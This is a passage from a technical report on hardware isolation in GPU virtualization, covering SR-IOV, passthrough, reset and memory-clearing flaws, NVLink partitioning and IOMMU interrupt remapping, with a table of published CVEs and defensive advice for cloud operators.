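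The quantum and the timeout are both unlimited by default, which suits guests that trust each other. An operator with hostile tenants should set both. A separate switch stops a misbehaving VF immediately, and the VF cannot run again until the host resets it.

The priority setting affects privacy as well as speed. At the default "low" priority, a VF gets a turn only if it has submitted work, so a guest can estimate when other guests are busy by measuring how long it waits. At "normal" priority, a VF gets its turn whether or not it has work, so waiting times reveal less, but the GPU sits idle during unused turns.

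On AMD cards, the host driver takes part in scheduling. The driver's jobs listed in AMD's *GIM* include "GPU scheduling for world switch", detecting hangs and resetting individual VFs. A world switch replaces one function's entire state on the GPU with another's.

GIM can present a whole GPU as a single VF. According to AMD's *GIM 8.0.0.K Release Note*, the April 2025 version supported one VF on each MI300X. Passthrough also gives one guest the whole GPU, but with a single VF the host keeps the PF, so it can still monitor and reset the card, and the guest does not get the controls reserved for the PF. No other guest shares the GPU at the same time, though other guests can use it before and after.

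### Messages from the guest to the host

The host assigns a VF through VFIO like any other device, and the guest loads a driver for it. On AMD accelerators, this is the GPU driver from ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing. The driver cannot read all the information it needs about the card through the VF, so it requests the rest from the PF driver.

On Intel GPUs, the GuC carries these messages without examining their contents (Wajdeczko, 2024, *drm/xe/guc*), so the PF driver alone has to treat them as hostile.

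The PF driver accepted very few kinds of request in the first version of this protocol. Wajdeczko, in *drm/xe/pf*, added handlers for two, a handshake and a query for information about the running hardware. The handshake has to come first. In it, the guest's driver proposes a version of the protocol, and Intel's code responds as follows:

1. If the guest has no preference, or wants a newer major version than the host knows, the host offers its latest version.
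2. If the guest wants a version older than the host's minimum, the host refuses.
3. If both have the same major version, they use the lower of the two minor versions.
4. After a success, the host records the version for that VF. After a failure, it erases any version it had recorded.

The guest controls two numbers here, and the host only compares and stores them. This protocol gives an attacker much less to work with than the requests that NVIDIA's manager accepts. It may grow, though, because every new feature that needs the PF driver's help, such as moving a running guest to another host, adds code that a guest can influence.

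The PF driver stores the agreed version in a list indexed by VF number. That number must come from the GuC rather than the guest's message, or one guest could impersonate another. The GuC therefore identifies the sender of each message, just as the GPU sets the ID on each memory request.

### Reset and reuse

When a guest shuts down, the hypervisor issues a function-level reset to its VF. This should return the VF to its starting state without disturbing other VFs. The GPU has to stop the old guest's work, clear the VF's registers and discard cached address translations. The PF driver has to discard its records for that VF, including the version from the handshake. The old guest's GPU memory also has to be erased.

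AMD listed a known issue with that last step in GIM's April 2025 release. A management function for clearing a VF's frame buffer, which is the VF's share of GPU memory, did not clear it. An operator who relied on this function between tenants might have exposed the old tenant's data to the new one, unless GIM also cleared the memory elsewhere. AMD did not state in the release note whether GIM did so.

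Reset is itself an attack surface because a guest can often deliberately trigger a reset by hanging its VF. If the reset of a single function fails, the host may have to reset the whole card, which interrupts every guest on it.

### Flaws that a guest could reach

A hostile guest with a VF can therefore attack through the message channel to the PF driver, the GPU's firmware, the engines and memory controllers, and the reset logic, all of which it shares with others. The table lists seven flaws from 2025 and 2026 that a guest could, or at least might, exploit through a VF. Scores marked with an asterisk use CVSS 4.0 and are not directly comparable with the others.

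| Disclosed | CVE number | Component | Bug class | Impact | Score | Affected products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CVE-2024-36312 | JPEG engine's memory control register | Missing isolation | Read and write the memory of the host and other guests | 8.8 | AMD MI300A, MI300X |
| August 2025 | CVE-2024-36346 | Power management firmware | Unchecked input | GPU reset | 6.0 | AMD MI300A, MI300X |
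| August 2025 | CVE-2025-38511 | Xe PF driver | Uncleared table entries | Possible access to others' GPU memory | Not given | Intel GPUs with their own memory |
| February 2026 | CVE-2025-48508 | Graphics engine's reset logic | Faulty state machine | Crash or reset of the host or GPU | 6.0 | AMD V710 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2024-36323 | JPEG engine's registers | Missing isolation | Read and write another guest's data | 8.8* | AMD MI300A, MI300X, MI308X, MI325X |
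| May 2026 | CVE-2024-36332 | GPU control registers | Missing isolation | Host reboot | 6.8* | AMD V710 |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-0427 | GPU firmware | Uncleared shared registers | Limited access to another guest's registers | 4.6* | AMD MI210, MI300X, MI325X, V710 |

CVE-2024-36312 is the most serious. According to AMD (2025), a guest could write to a register it should not have been able to reach, and so gain access to any physical memory belonging to the host or other guests. That amounts to a guest-to-host escape that doesn't require corrupting any host software first.

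AMD does not explain why the IOMMU failed to stop this. The register may have controlled which function's ID the JPEG engine used, so its requests could have reached the IOMMU under the PF's ID. "Physical memory" might also refer to memory on the card, which the IOMMU does not protect. In either case, the guest would have got through even if the host's IOMMU page tables were correct.

AMD rated this flaw's scope as "changed". If it had chosen "unchanged", as NVIDIA did for several flaws in its manager, the score would have been 7.8.

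The JPEG engine appears again in AMD's May 2026 bulletin, which describes how a guest could access the registers of JPEG cores belonging to another guest, and through them that guest's data (AMD, 2026). JPEG decoding is a minor feature of an accelerator built for scientific computing and machine learning, so it may well have received less attention than the compute engines, but the JPEG engine can read and write memory just as they can.

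AMD (2024) had already reported a flaw in the power management firmware, CVE-2023-20513, in which a malicious VF could send a malformed message and cause a denial of service. CVE-2024-36346 is nearly the same problem in a newer product. All guests on a card share one set of power controls, so the firmware has to reject unreasonable requests from any guest.

Anyone searching AMD's bulletins for CVE-2025-48508 could easily miss it. Tenable's *CVE-2025-48508* (2026) describes a guest that controls the GPU's reset operation, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-48508* (2026) names the V710 as the affected product. But in its February bulletin, AMD (2026) described an unrelated flaw in a Windows clean-up tool under that number. The May bulletin has almost the same text under a different number, so AMD probably pasted the February description into the wrong row.

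### Flaws that may or may not be reachable

Other entries in AMD's bulletins involve SR-IOV but don't mention a guest. Two of these are in GIM. CVE-2025-54517 is an out-of-bounds write in the code that handles a request for diagnostic data, and CVE-2025-52532 is a race condition that can overflow a buffer. Both involve requests that programs on the host can send but a guest cannot. An attacker who had already taken over a host process, such as QEMU, might be able to use CVE-2025-54517 to take over the kernel, if the host allowed that process to open GIM's interface.

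The researcher Maher Azzouzi reported both flaws. AMD's earliest fixes date from June 2025, about six weeks after it published GIM's source code. The timing suggests that the published code helped him find the flaws, although he could have found them some other way.

Four more flaws concern commands that set up SR-IOV on the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor inside the GPU. Judging by their names, the commands divide the chip among functions, load graphics firmware, check a trusted program's compatibility and copy a VF's registers between the chip's parts. All four require high privileges to exploit and have low scores, from 1.8 to 4.7. The PF driver presumably sends these commands, in which case an attacker would already have to control the host.

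In CVE-2024-36319, AMD left debugging code active in its video firmware, and a crafted command could make that firmware read and write hardware registers. The affected products include the MI300X and the V710, both of which support VFs. AMD does not say whether a guest could send the command. It is safer to assume that one could, since guests normally submit video work to the same firmware.

### What the small number of reports shows

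Seven flaws is not many for two vendors over two years, and they differ in kind from those in NVIDIA's manager. Three come from missing isolation between registers, and two from uncleared state. None is clearly a buffer overflow or a use-after-free. This is roughly what one would expect after moving the work from host software to hardware. Memory errors become rarer, but the kind of omission that threatened GVT-g's lists reappears in the chip.

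This does not show that the hardware is safer. AMD found three of the seven flaws itself, and Microsoft, which runs a large cloud, reported another. Outsiders face the same obstacles as with NVIDIA's manager, and without the design documents they also have to guess which registers exist and what they do. The open source code of GIM and Xe helps only with the host's side, where few of these flaws were.

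Publication is also slow. AMD released its fix for CVE-2024-36323 in December 2024 and disclosed the flaw in May 2026, 17 months later. Most of what AMD published in these two years therefore describes flaws it had fixed well before, and those it fixed in 2026 may not appear until 2027 or later. Such a delay protects operators who install every update, but those who wait for a CVE number before updating would have run vulnerable hosts for more than a year.

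AMD's fix for both JPEG flaws is ROCm 6.3, but ROCm runs in the guest, where an update cannot stop a hostile tenant. The release presumably comes with new firmware or settings that the host applies, and an operator should confirm that the host has them. The fix for CVE-2026-0427 on AMD's accelerators is clearer, because it is a new version of GIM, the host driver.

### Evidence from network cards

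Network cards had VFs long before GPUs did, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly. Smolyar, Ben-Yehuda and Tsafrir showed that one guest could stop the network traffic of every other guest on the same card without breaking memory isolation.

They used the pause frame, a message that a network device sends when it is receiving data faster than it can process it. The switch at the other end of the cable then stops sending for a while. The longest pause that a frame can request is 65,535 units of 512 bit times:

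65,535 × 512 ≈ 33.6 million bit times

At 10 gigabits per second this takes 3.36 milliseconds, so an attacker can keep the link idle by sending about 300 frames a second, which requires only 155 kilobits per second.

Smolyar and colleagues gave two guests one VF each on an Intel network card and had one of them send pause frames. At 300 frames a second, the other guest's incoming traffic stopped. At half that rate, its delays rose to 250% of normal. They got the same result with a Broadcom card. The cards' checks for forged sender addresses did not help because the attacker used its own address.

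The switch was working correctly. It was connected to the card by one cable and treated it as one device, so it could not detect that the pause request came from only one of several guests. Smolyar (2015), in *CVE request -- Ethernet flow control vulnerability in SRIOV devices*, therefore described the problem as a design flaw in how people deploy such cards, not as a bug in one product.

A third vendor's card did worse, locking up entirely when a guest sent pause frames through its VF and recovering only when someone reloaded the PF driver on the host. The researchers attributed the lockup to the firmware and reported it to the vendor.

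GPUs can lock up in the same way. In both CVE-2024-36346 and CVE-2025-48508, a guest takes down shared hardware through its own VF.

The pause attack carries over less well to GPUs because they have nothing quite like a pause frame, which lets one sender stop traffic on a shared link with almost no effort. To slow its neighbours, a guest usually has to generate a lot of work itself, for instance by saturating the memory controllers or the PCI Express link. Time limits don't fully prevent this, because one guest's video work may run alongside another's calculations. But the result is normally a slowdown rather than a complete stop, and the host may notice the heavy use.

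Smolyar and colleagues also warn that a guest could cause pauses simply by not emptying its receive buffer, because some network cards monitor each VF's buffer and send a pause frame themselves when it fills up. The card would send those frames under the PF's address, so a filter that blocks pause frames from VFs would let them through. GPU firmware also performs operations for guests, and if it uses its own privileges to do so, later identity checks will not catch the abuse.

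The researchers stopped the attack with a filter, placed between the card and the switch, that dropped pause frames from VFs. The filter had no measurable effect on performance after they subtracted the 55 microseconds added by running it in software. They concluded that it belongs inside the card, because making the host inspect every frame would give up the speed that is the reason for using SR-IOV. GPU operators likewise depend on the vendor for a real repair if the hardware lets one guest disturb another. Until then, they can limit the guests' time or stop sharing the card.

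### GPU partitioning on Hyper-V

Microsoft replaced RemoteFX's GPU sharing with GPU partitioning, which assigns VFs to Hyper-V guests. An administrator divides a card into equal partitions, choosing from the counts the driver supports. An NVIDIA A40, for example, might allow 2, 4, 8 or 16 partitions. Each guest can have one partition, which Hyper-V selects.

Microsoft describes SR-IOV as providing "a hardware-backed security boundary with predictable performance". SR-IOV is a large improvement on RemoteFX, but this description overstates what the hardware can guarantee. The V710 flaw that Microsoft reported let a guest crash the GPU or the host. Host software is also involved. On NVIDIA cards, GPU partitioning requires NVIDIA's vGPU driver on the host, so flaws in the Windows version of the vGPU manager matter there too.

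*GPU Partitioning in Windows Server 2025 Hyper-V* (OrinThomas, 2025) lists an IOMMU (Intel VT-d or AMD-Vi) with DMA remapping as a requirement for GPU partitioning. The IOMMU serves its usual protective role here, mapping memory securely between the host and its guests. The administrator also has to enable SR-IOV in the server's firmware. If it is off, the management software may show the card's status as "Paravirtualization", meaning that the driver could support partitioning but the platform does not.

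The main documentation page mentions the IOMMU only for live migration, which requires an IOMMU feature called DMA bit tracking. During a live migration, Hyper-V copies the guest's memory to the new host while the guest keeps running, then recopies any pages that have changed. The CPU records which pages its own programs change, but not which pages a GPU changes by DMA. An IOMMU with bit tracking records those changes. Without it, some of the guest's pages could be out of date on the new host, so Hyper-V restarts the guest there instead of moving it live.

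A server without an IOMMU may lose more than live migration, which an administrator who read only that page could miss. Microsoft's *System requirements for Hyper-V on Windows Server* requires DMA remapping and interrupt remapping for assigning whole devices, and describes these requirements as similar to those for SR-IOV. A server that lacks these features should not run partitioned GPUs for tenants who don't trust each other, regardless of whether it supports live migration.

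## Whole-GPU passthrough: what a guest with full device control can do

Passthrough gives one guest the whole GPU, whereas partitioning leaves the host in charge of part of it. Belkhiri and Dagenais cite Google Cloud as an example of a service that uses passthrough. The guest has no other guests on the GPU to attack, and it cannot reach most of the host software that sharing exposes. But it controls a device on the same bus as the host's other hardware, and another customer will probably use that device next.

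### What the guest gains

*GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on attacks that corrupt GPU memory, describes a party as privileged on a GPU if it can do what the kernel driver can, such as read any GPU memory or issue control commands. With passthrough, the guest's administrator has these powers.

The host's only driver for the card is vfio-pci, VFIO's generic PCI driver, which contains very little GPU-specific code. The guest therefore has no shader compiler, command scanner or Virtual GPU Manager on the host to attack.

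| Part of the card | What a hostile guest can do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Control registers | Read and write nearly all of them directly | The IOMMU, for system memory only |
| GPU page tables | Map any part of GPU memory | No other guest's data is there, provided the host has cleared it |
| Firmware loading | Try to start the GPU's internal processors with its own code | Signature checks in the GPU |
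| Power and clock controls | Hang the card or change how it runs | Limits in the hardware and firmware |
| Internal resets | Restart parts of the card at any time | The host can reset the card again |
| PCI configuration space | Write to any register that VFIO passes through | Filtering by VFIO and QEMU |

While the guest is running, it can harm only itself with most of these powers. For example, a tenant who hangs the GPU loses a service they are paying for. The damage becomes a problem for the host if it spreads across the PCI Express bus or remains when the next guest starts.

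### What VFIO and QEMU still intercept

The guest uses the card's ordinary registers directly, but every access to configuration space traps. A PCI Express function has 4,096 bytes of configuration space. The first 256 bytes date from conventional PCI and begin with a 64-byte header, and the rest is the extended space. The header is followed by capabilities, which are groups of registers for purposes such as power management. Each capability contains the location of the next, so software can follow the chain.

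*VFIO: Very Frightening I/O?*, presented by Rajapaksha, Koteshwara and colleagues at the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025, sorts these registers by what happens when a guest uses them. VFIO emulates some registers and hides others, and QEMU emulates a few more. Both let some accesses through to the real card. VFIO also lets through accesses to the remaining offsets, which are unassigned (they belong to no capability the card declares).

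Emulation matters most for the registers that set where the card appears in the host's address space. A guest that could change them might map its card onto another device's addresses. VFIO keeps the real values and lets the guest change only a copy.

The host also keeps control of resets that the guest requests through configuration space. *Avoid saving error values for config space* (Ali, 2025), a proposal for letting guests recover from device errors, explains that QEMU intercepts the guest's reset instruction and asks VFIO to reset the device. The host doesn't control resets that the guest triggers through the GPU's own registers, because those resets never trap.

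Even without a hostile guest, the host's own accesses can cause device errors. QEMU reads the card's ROM in large pieces to keep a copy of it. After a kernel change allowed VFIO to read eight bytes at a time, some devices, including Intel's X710 network card, responded with PCI Express errors. Kevin Tian (2025), in *vfio/pci*, proposed turning off eight-byte ROM reads for every device because nobody could list all the faulty ones.

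### Configuration writes that crash the host

Rajapaksha and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by fuzzing, which means testing a system with random input. They wrote random data to random offsets in the configuration space of several devices and found ten failures in four types of device.

| Device | Failures | Tested from | Writes needed | Outcome | Location of the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
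| NVMe drive | 4 | A guest | One | Two host crashes (one listed with a device reset), two device crashes | Unassigned, extended space |
| GPU | 3 | A guest | One in one case, several in two | Three host crashes | Unassigned, extended space |
| Network card | 1 | A guest | One | Host crash | Power management capability, first 256 bytes |
| SmartNIC (a network card with its own processors) | 2 | A machine without a hypervisor | One in one case, several in the other | Device crash in both, with possible loss of connectivity in one | Extended space, under investigation by the vendor |

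The researchers use "device crash" to mean that nobody can assign the device to another guest until the whole host restarts, which interrupts all the other guests on that host.

The talk's abstract describes the cause as "legal but unexpected writes". The guest breaks no rule that VFIO enforces. From the researchers' accounts, a host crash goes roughly like this:

1. The guest writes to an unassigned offset, and the write traps.
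2. VFIO has no rule against the write and forwards it to the card.
3. The offset belongs to a hidden register that the vendor uses for its own purposes, and the card misbehaves.
4. The PCI Express port above the card reports a fatal error, or the CPU raises a machine check, its alarm for serious hardware faults.
5. The host hangs or restarts.

The IOMMU cannot help, because this request travels from the CPU to the device.

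The extent of the problem is unclear. In *vfio/pci*, a spring 2025 discussion of a proposed kernel patch, Rajapaksha reported failures on five GPUs and storage devices from two vendors. One device failed in the same way on two systems, so the researchers suspected the device more than the server. They had told both vendors more than two months earlier and still had no explanation. Their material doesn't name the models, so operators can't look up whether a particular GPU is affected.

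### Where to block the writes

Rajapaksha's patch, *block accesses to unassigned PCI config regions* (2025), would let an administrator block guests' reads or writes to unassigned offsets, exempt particular devices, and log every attempt. A reviewer had to infer from the code that "unassigned" meant everything outside the header and the declared capabilities, and first asked for a definition.

Alex Williamson, who wrote the early VFIO material, had the more basic objection that the patch might only hide a badly designed device. A card that misbehaves after a bad configuration write may also misbehave after a bad write to its ordinary registers, which the host cannot filter. VFIO has generally relied on hardware to contain errors, because trapping every access would make passthrough too slow to be worthwhile.

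Another kernel developer, Jason Gunthorpe, thought a card that fails to answer a configuration request has a bug. He also considered a server unsuitable for virtualization if its firmware turns PCI Express errors into machine checks, because the host then cannot contain them. He preferred to put the filter in QEMU. Rajapaksha replied that a filter there would not cover programs that use devices through VFIO without QEMU.

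By December the options were these:

| Option | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block unassigned offsets in VFIO | The host refuses the guest's reads, writes or both | Some drivers need these registers |
| Filter in QEMU | QEMU applies a similar block | Programs that use VFIO directly can avoid it |
| List the valid offsets for each device | VFIO checks every access against the list | Someone has to supply an accurate list, most likely in the device's driver |
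| Emulate an older i440 chipset | The guest has no access to extended configuration space | Drivers lose any features located there |
| Use a kernel lockdown mode | The host forbids all configuration writes by guests | Ordinary drivers need some of these writes |

Either blocking unassigned offsets or using the older chipset would have prevented seven of the eight failures that the researchers caused from a guest. Neither would have prevented the eighth, on the network card, because the register involved belongs to a declared capability in the first 256 bytes. Filtering is still worthwhile because configuration accesses are rare and already trap, so checking them adds little overhead.

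Williamson's objection has not been resolved. The researchers had only begun to fuzz the ordinary registers. All the failures they had found so far involved physical functions, and they did not yet know whether virtual functions were safer. They have published their fuzzing tool, so operators can test their cards before renting them out.

None of the ten failures gave a guest control of the host or access to anyone's data, but a single write that takes down a server shared by many customers is still a serious problem for a cloud provider.

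### Data left in GPU memory

In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment* (2014), Maurice, Neumann and colleagues tested whether a guest could read data that the GPU's previous user had left behind. They distinguish a parallel attacker, who uses the GPU at the same time as the victim, from a serial attacker, who uses it before or after the victim. Passthrough rules out the parallel attacker.

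They wrote two programs. One filled GPU memory with recognizable strings and then freed it. The other allocated memory, without writing anything to it, and searched it for those strings. Between the two runs they did one of the following:

- changed to another user account
- restarted the guest or the machine without cutting the power
- reset the GPU with NVIDIA's management tool
- stopped the guest and started a different one
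- restarted the machine completely.

The tests ran on machines without a hypervisor, on KVM and Xen with the IOMMU enabled, and on an Amazon GPU instance. The search program used ordinary CUDA calls and needed no administrator rights.

*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) summarizes tests in which a guest could recover data left on the GPU by the previous guest. Recovery depended largely on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores check bits alongside the data to detect and repair errors. Without a hypervisor, data survived a soft restart or a GPU reset only if ECC was off, and it never survived a complete restart. Results in the virtualized and cloud tests were similar.

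ECC protected privacy only as a side effect. When a card starts using ECC, it has to write known contents to all its memory so that the check bits match, and this erases whatever was there. Maurice and colleagues found no case in which the card cleared its memory for security reasons. An operator who turned ECC off to gain memory or speed would have lost this protection, probably without knowing it existed.

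The Amazon result is weaker than the laboratory results. After giving up an instance, the researchers could not be sure that their next one was on the same physical machine, so they may have found nothing because they were searching a different card.

They also tried to read the GPU's memory through its PCI interface, bypassing CUDA. This method needs administrator rights but can expose the whole memory, including parts that CUDA does not make available. According to the survey, the method recovered data after a soft restart or GPU reset on machines without a hypervisor, but not in the virtualized or cloud tests.

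*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains why passthrough clouds are exposed to this attack. The server stays on when one guest shuts down and another starts, so the GPU keeps power and its memory keeps its contents unless something erases them.

These experiments used NVIDIA cards that are more than a decade old, and NVIDIA's current driver does erase memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes how it does this. The kernel driver opens a channel to the GPU's copy engine and uses it to overwrite the memory. In confidential computing mode, which protects a guest's data even from the host, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU. SEC2 checks the signature, fills the memory with zeros and reports back after each block.

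With passthrough, the guest runs the kernel driver that orders the GPU to erase its memory. If the guest crashes or the host kills it, the driver may never send that order. The next guest's driver could erase the memory when it starts, but a hostile tenant would use a driver that skips this step and reads what the previous guest left. Signing commands prevents tampering on the way to the GPU, but doesn't ensure that the driver sends them.

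The operator therefore has to make sure the memory is clean before the next guest starts. The host could use a reset known to erase it, attach its own driver and overwrite everything, or cut the card's power. Maurice and colleagues' method is a good way to check the result. The operator writes a pattern from one guest, ends that guest, and searches for the pattern from another. The test should cover crashes and forced shutdowns as well as orderly ones, because the driver can clean up only during an orderly shutdown.

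### Incomplete resets

As with a virtual function, the reset between guests must clear much more than memory. The PCI Express standard forbids a device from keeping readable secrets after a function-level reset, but some GPUs do not support one. For those GPUs, the host must reset the whole bus segment, including any other devices on it, or cut the power.

Resets can also fail because the host and the device disagree about timing. In naff's *PCI passthrough of NVMe drive broken since 7.2.2* (2026), a forum thread, another user traces such a failure in a Samsung 990 PRO drive:

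1. VFIO resets the drive as the guest starts.
2. The drive has declared that it is ready immediately after a reset, so the kernel does not wait.
3. With older firmware, the drive actually needs between 1 and 7 milliseconds.
4. The kernel's attempt to restore the drive's configuration arrives too early and has no effect.
5. VFIO reads back a value consisting entirely of ones, saves it as the drive's configuration, and later writes it back.

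Linux 7.2 exposed the problem by removing some retries that its developers thought unnecessary. The drive had always made a false declaration, and the retries had been compensating for it.

Thomas (2025) reported in *Regression* that passthrough of an NVIDIA card stopped working after an upgrade from Linux 6.12.10 to 6.13.0, and that the card's audio device disappeared. Turning off power management for PCI Express ports restored it.

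In both cases, the owner noticed because the device stopped working. A reset that leaves the card working but doesn't clear all of the previous guest's state would be much harder to notice. A hostile guest can also leave the card in a state from which the vendor may never have tested a reset. If a reset fails or times out, the host should take the card out of service until a power cycle, even if the card still responds.

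### Firmware that outlasts a guest

Malicious firmware that a guest's driver loads at start-up disappears when the card loses power, and a thorough reset should remove it too.

The card's flash memory is a greater concern because it keeps its contents without power. It holds the GPU's start-up code and often an option ROM, a small program that the server's firmware can run at boot so that the screen works before the operating system loads. A guest that rewrote the start-up code could leave malicious code on the card for the next tenant. If it rewrote the option ROM, its code could run on the host's CPU at the next restart, before the hypervisor loads.

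Signed firmware is the main defence. The vendor signs each version with a private key, and the GPU checks the signature against a public key built into the chip before running the code. A guest may still be able to write to the flash, but the GPU won't run code without a valid signature. UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the programs a server runs at start-up, can also reject an unsigned option ROM. An operator whose GPUs don't drive a screen can turn option ROMs off.

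Even if a GPU checks firmware signatures, a guest could install a genuine old release with a known flaw and exploit it later, provided the GPU accepts old versions. The signature may also not cover settings stored in flash. A guest that manages to erase the flash can leave the card unable to start, because the GPU no longer has valid code to run.

Between tenants, operators can compare the card's flash contents with a known good copy. This is less reliable if the card's own firmware has to supply the contents, because compromised firmware could return the clean copy. If the GPU can measure its firmware in hardware and sign the result, that is a better check.

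Attaching the vendor's driver on the host to run these checks is itself risky, because the driver reads registers and tables on a card that a hostile guest may have just controlled. Power-cycling the card first removes most of what the guest could have left, but not changes to the flash.

### NVLink traffic does not reach the IOMMU

Servers for machine learning often contain eight GPUs with direct connections between them. NVIDIA calls its version NVLink. Its *Fabric Manager* guide describes NVSwitch, a chip that joins many NVLinks so that every GPU can communicate with every other at full speed.

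Suppose guest A has GPUs 0 to 3 in such a server and guest B has GPUs 4 to 7. Guest A's driver creates a GPU page-table entry that points to memory on GPU 5 and starts a copy. GPU 0 sends the write over NVLink to a switch, which passes it to GPU 5. The write never crosses PCI Express, so the IOMMU doesn't check it, even if the host has set up the IOMMU's tables correctly.

The switches therefore have to keep the guests apart. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software configures the switches. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* describes an arrangement in which the host gives the switches to a small service guest, which runs Fabric Manager and divides the GPUs into partitions. Tenants' guests receive only GPUs and cannot see the switches. In the example above, the switches would carry no traffic between GPUs 0 to 3 and GPUs 4 to 7.

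NVIDIA says that NVLink partitions never share links and that each link belongs to one tenant. It also warns that partitioning doesn't isolate other networks or storage, and suggests that many customers don't need it because their job scheduler and IMEX, NVIDIA's software for sharing GPU memory between machines, isolate users well enough. That is reasonable for a laboratory that manages the machines its staff share. But a cloud tenant with administrator rights may control the software on their side, so a public cloud needs the switch to enforce the isolation.

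The IOMMU covers only system memory, but the infrastructure company Armada credits it with protecting GPU memory. Armada therefore goes too far in claiming that the IOMMU and NVLink partitions together "guarantee" that tenants cannot access each other's GPUs. The guarantee also depends on Fabric Manager setting up each partition before its guest starts and keeping it in place until the guest has gone.

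Operators may have to write some of that code themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Known Limitations*, running two guests with four GPUs each requires partitioning the switches and writing custom programs to control Fabric Manager. A mistake in the order of these steps could connect two tenants' GPUs without causing an error. The service guest is also a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can change every partition on the server.

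### Xen's warning

Xen Project's *Support statement for this release* lists PCI passthrough on x86 as "Supported, with caveats", and only on systems with an IOMMU. The most important caveat is that passthrough is "generally not safe" for exposing "a physical device to completely untrusted guests". Xen's developers attribute this to "hardware limitations (affecting any operating system or hypervisor)", so switching to KVM or Hyper-V would not avoid the problem. They drafted the passthrough section in November 2017.

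The Xen Project added another restriction in August 2024. *Xen Security Advisory 461 v2 (CVE-2024-31146)* withdraws security support for passing through a device that shares resources with another. Hypervisors map memory in pages of at least 4 KiB, so if two devices have registers in the same page, a guest that gets one device can reach the other's registers. Devices can also share an interrupt line. The project could not rule out privilege escalation, information leaks or denial of service. It advises passing through only virtual functions or well-separated devices, or giving all the devices that share a resource to the same guest.

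According to the same support statement, passthrough has a "significant security benefit" when it moves drivers out of domain 0, the privileged guest that manages a Xen host. The operator gives the device to a separate guest, called a driver domain, so a flaw in the driver compromises that guest first. A driver domain initially runs the operator's own software, but a cloud tenant may be hostile from the start.

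The case for passthrough in a public cloud is that the alternatives expose more host code, such as NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which has had recurring flaws. Passthrough mostly has different known problems, such as host crashes and leftover data. Operators can reduce these with configuration filters, tested cleaning procedures and cards that reset properly, but only NVIDIA can fix flaws in its manager.

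That makes passthrough the better choice for tenants who don't trust each other, as long as the IOMMU isolates the card and the operator has tested the exact card and server. Xen's warning still applies to untested hardware. An operator who can't test the hardware can limit the damage by keeping GPU guests on separate servers, as the cloud provider Fly.io did.

Passthrough also makes the host harder to update. NVIDIA does not support live migration with GPU passthrough, and Xen's passthrough is also incompatible with migration. An operator who needs to restart a host for a security fix must first shut down the guests that use passthrough, which is a reason to delay the restart.

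Such fixes remain necessary because a passthrough guest still runs on an ordinary hypervisor and normally has other virtual devices. In October 2026, Yibelo's *PwnEscape* (2026) described a guest-to-host escape on KVM hosts that involves no assigned device. According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), the flaw is about 18 years old and is in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code, which a guest can reach through a virtio network device. It let a guest read host memory or crash the host, and the researcher also ran code as root on his own test hosts. Another flaw from that year, Januscape, was in KVM itself and affected both AMD and Intel processors, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). A guest with its own GPU and a virtio network card could have attempted either escape without using the GPU.

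## How the IOMMU contains a malicious guest, and where it has failed

A guest has to get past the IOMMU's translation tables to attack host memory through an assigned GPU. Researchers who tested this basic protection found that it works. Most of the failures they identified involve requests that the IOMMU did not check against an up-to-date table, or memory that the host had deliberately opened to the device.

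### What the IOMMU separates in each mode

| How the guest gets the GPU | Requester ID on the guest's DMA | Separates guest from host | Separates guest from guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU passthrough | The card's, which no other guest is using | Yes | Yes |
| SR-IOV | That of the guest's virtual function | Yes, if the GPU labels requests correctly | Yes, if the GPU labels requests correctly |
| Mediated virtual GPU with one physical function | The card's, for every guest | Only as far as the host limits the whole card | No |
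| API forwarding | The card's, under the host's own driver | Only as far as the host limits the whole card | No |

NVIDIA vGPU belongs in the second or third row, depending on whether the card has virtual functions.

The table covers only system memory because the IOMMU does not protect GPU memory. The IOMMU also lets the device access any host memory that a driver has mapped for it.

In *On the Feasibility of Software Attacks on Commodity Virtual Machine Monitors* (2014), Pék, Lanzi and colleagues tested passthrough of an Intel network card on Xen and KVM. They had a guest's driver point the card at another guest's memory, and the IOMMU blocked the request. When they tried the host's addresses, the IOMMU translated them into addresses inside the guest's own memory. The card could read all of its own guest's memory, including the guest kernel's, because the host makes one IOMMU translation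 table for the whole guest.

They also tried several attacks that earlier researchers had proposed but not always tested, such as moving one device's registers on top of another's. None affected anything outside the attacker's guest. These results should carry over to a GPU under passthrough, since the IOMMU treats requests from every kind of device the same way. The results are weaker evidence for SR-IOV, where the protection also depends on how each GPU labels its requests.

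### Forged interrupts

Devices use memory writes to interrupt the CPU as well as to move data. In a message-signalled interrupt (MSI), the device writes a short message to a reserved range of addresses, and the hardware turns it into an interrupt. The message specifies the target CPU and a vector, the number that selects which handler the CPU runs.

The IOMMU's memory tables don't cover this range. Without another check, a guest could have its device send any interrupt vector to any CPU, including those the host reserves for itself. In *Following the White Rabbit* (2011), Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska used forged interrupts to run code with the hypervisor's privileges on a Xen machine without active interrupt remapping, according to Pék and colleagues.

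Interrupt remapping is a separate function of the IOMMU, and works like this:

1. The host fills a table with the interrupts that each device may send.
2. The device's message contains an index into this table instead of a vector.
3. The IOMMU checks that the requester ID on the message matches the table entry.
4. If it does, the IOMMU delivers the interrupt with the vector and CPU that the host chose.

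Intel's hardware can also accept the older message format, which skips the table. Pék and colleagues found that the only way to block these messages completely was to turn on x2APIC mode, a newer way of running the CPU's interrupt controllers. KVM turned it on by default on hardware that supported it, but administrators of older Xen versions had to turn it on themselves.

Interrupt remapping also depends on identifying the device that sent each message. In CVE-2013-1952, which the Xen developers reported, interrupts from bridge devices did not identify their source, so a guest that owned a bridge could send arbitrary interrupts to the host.

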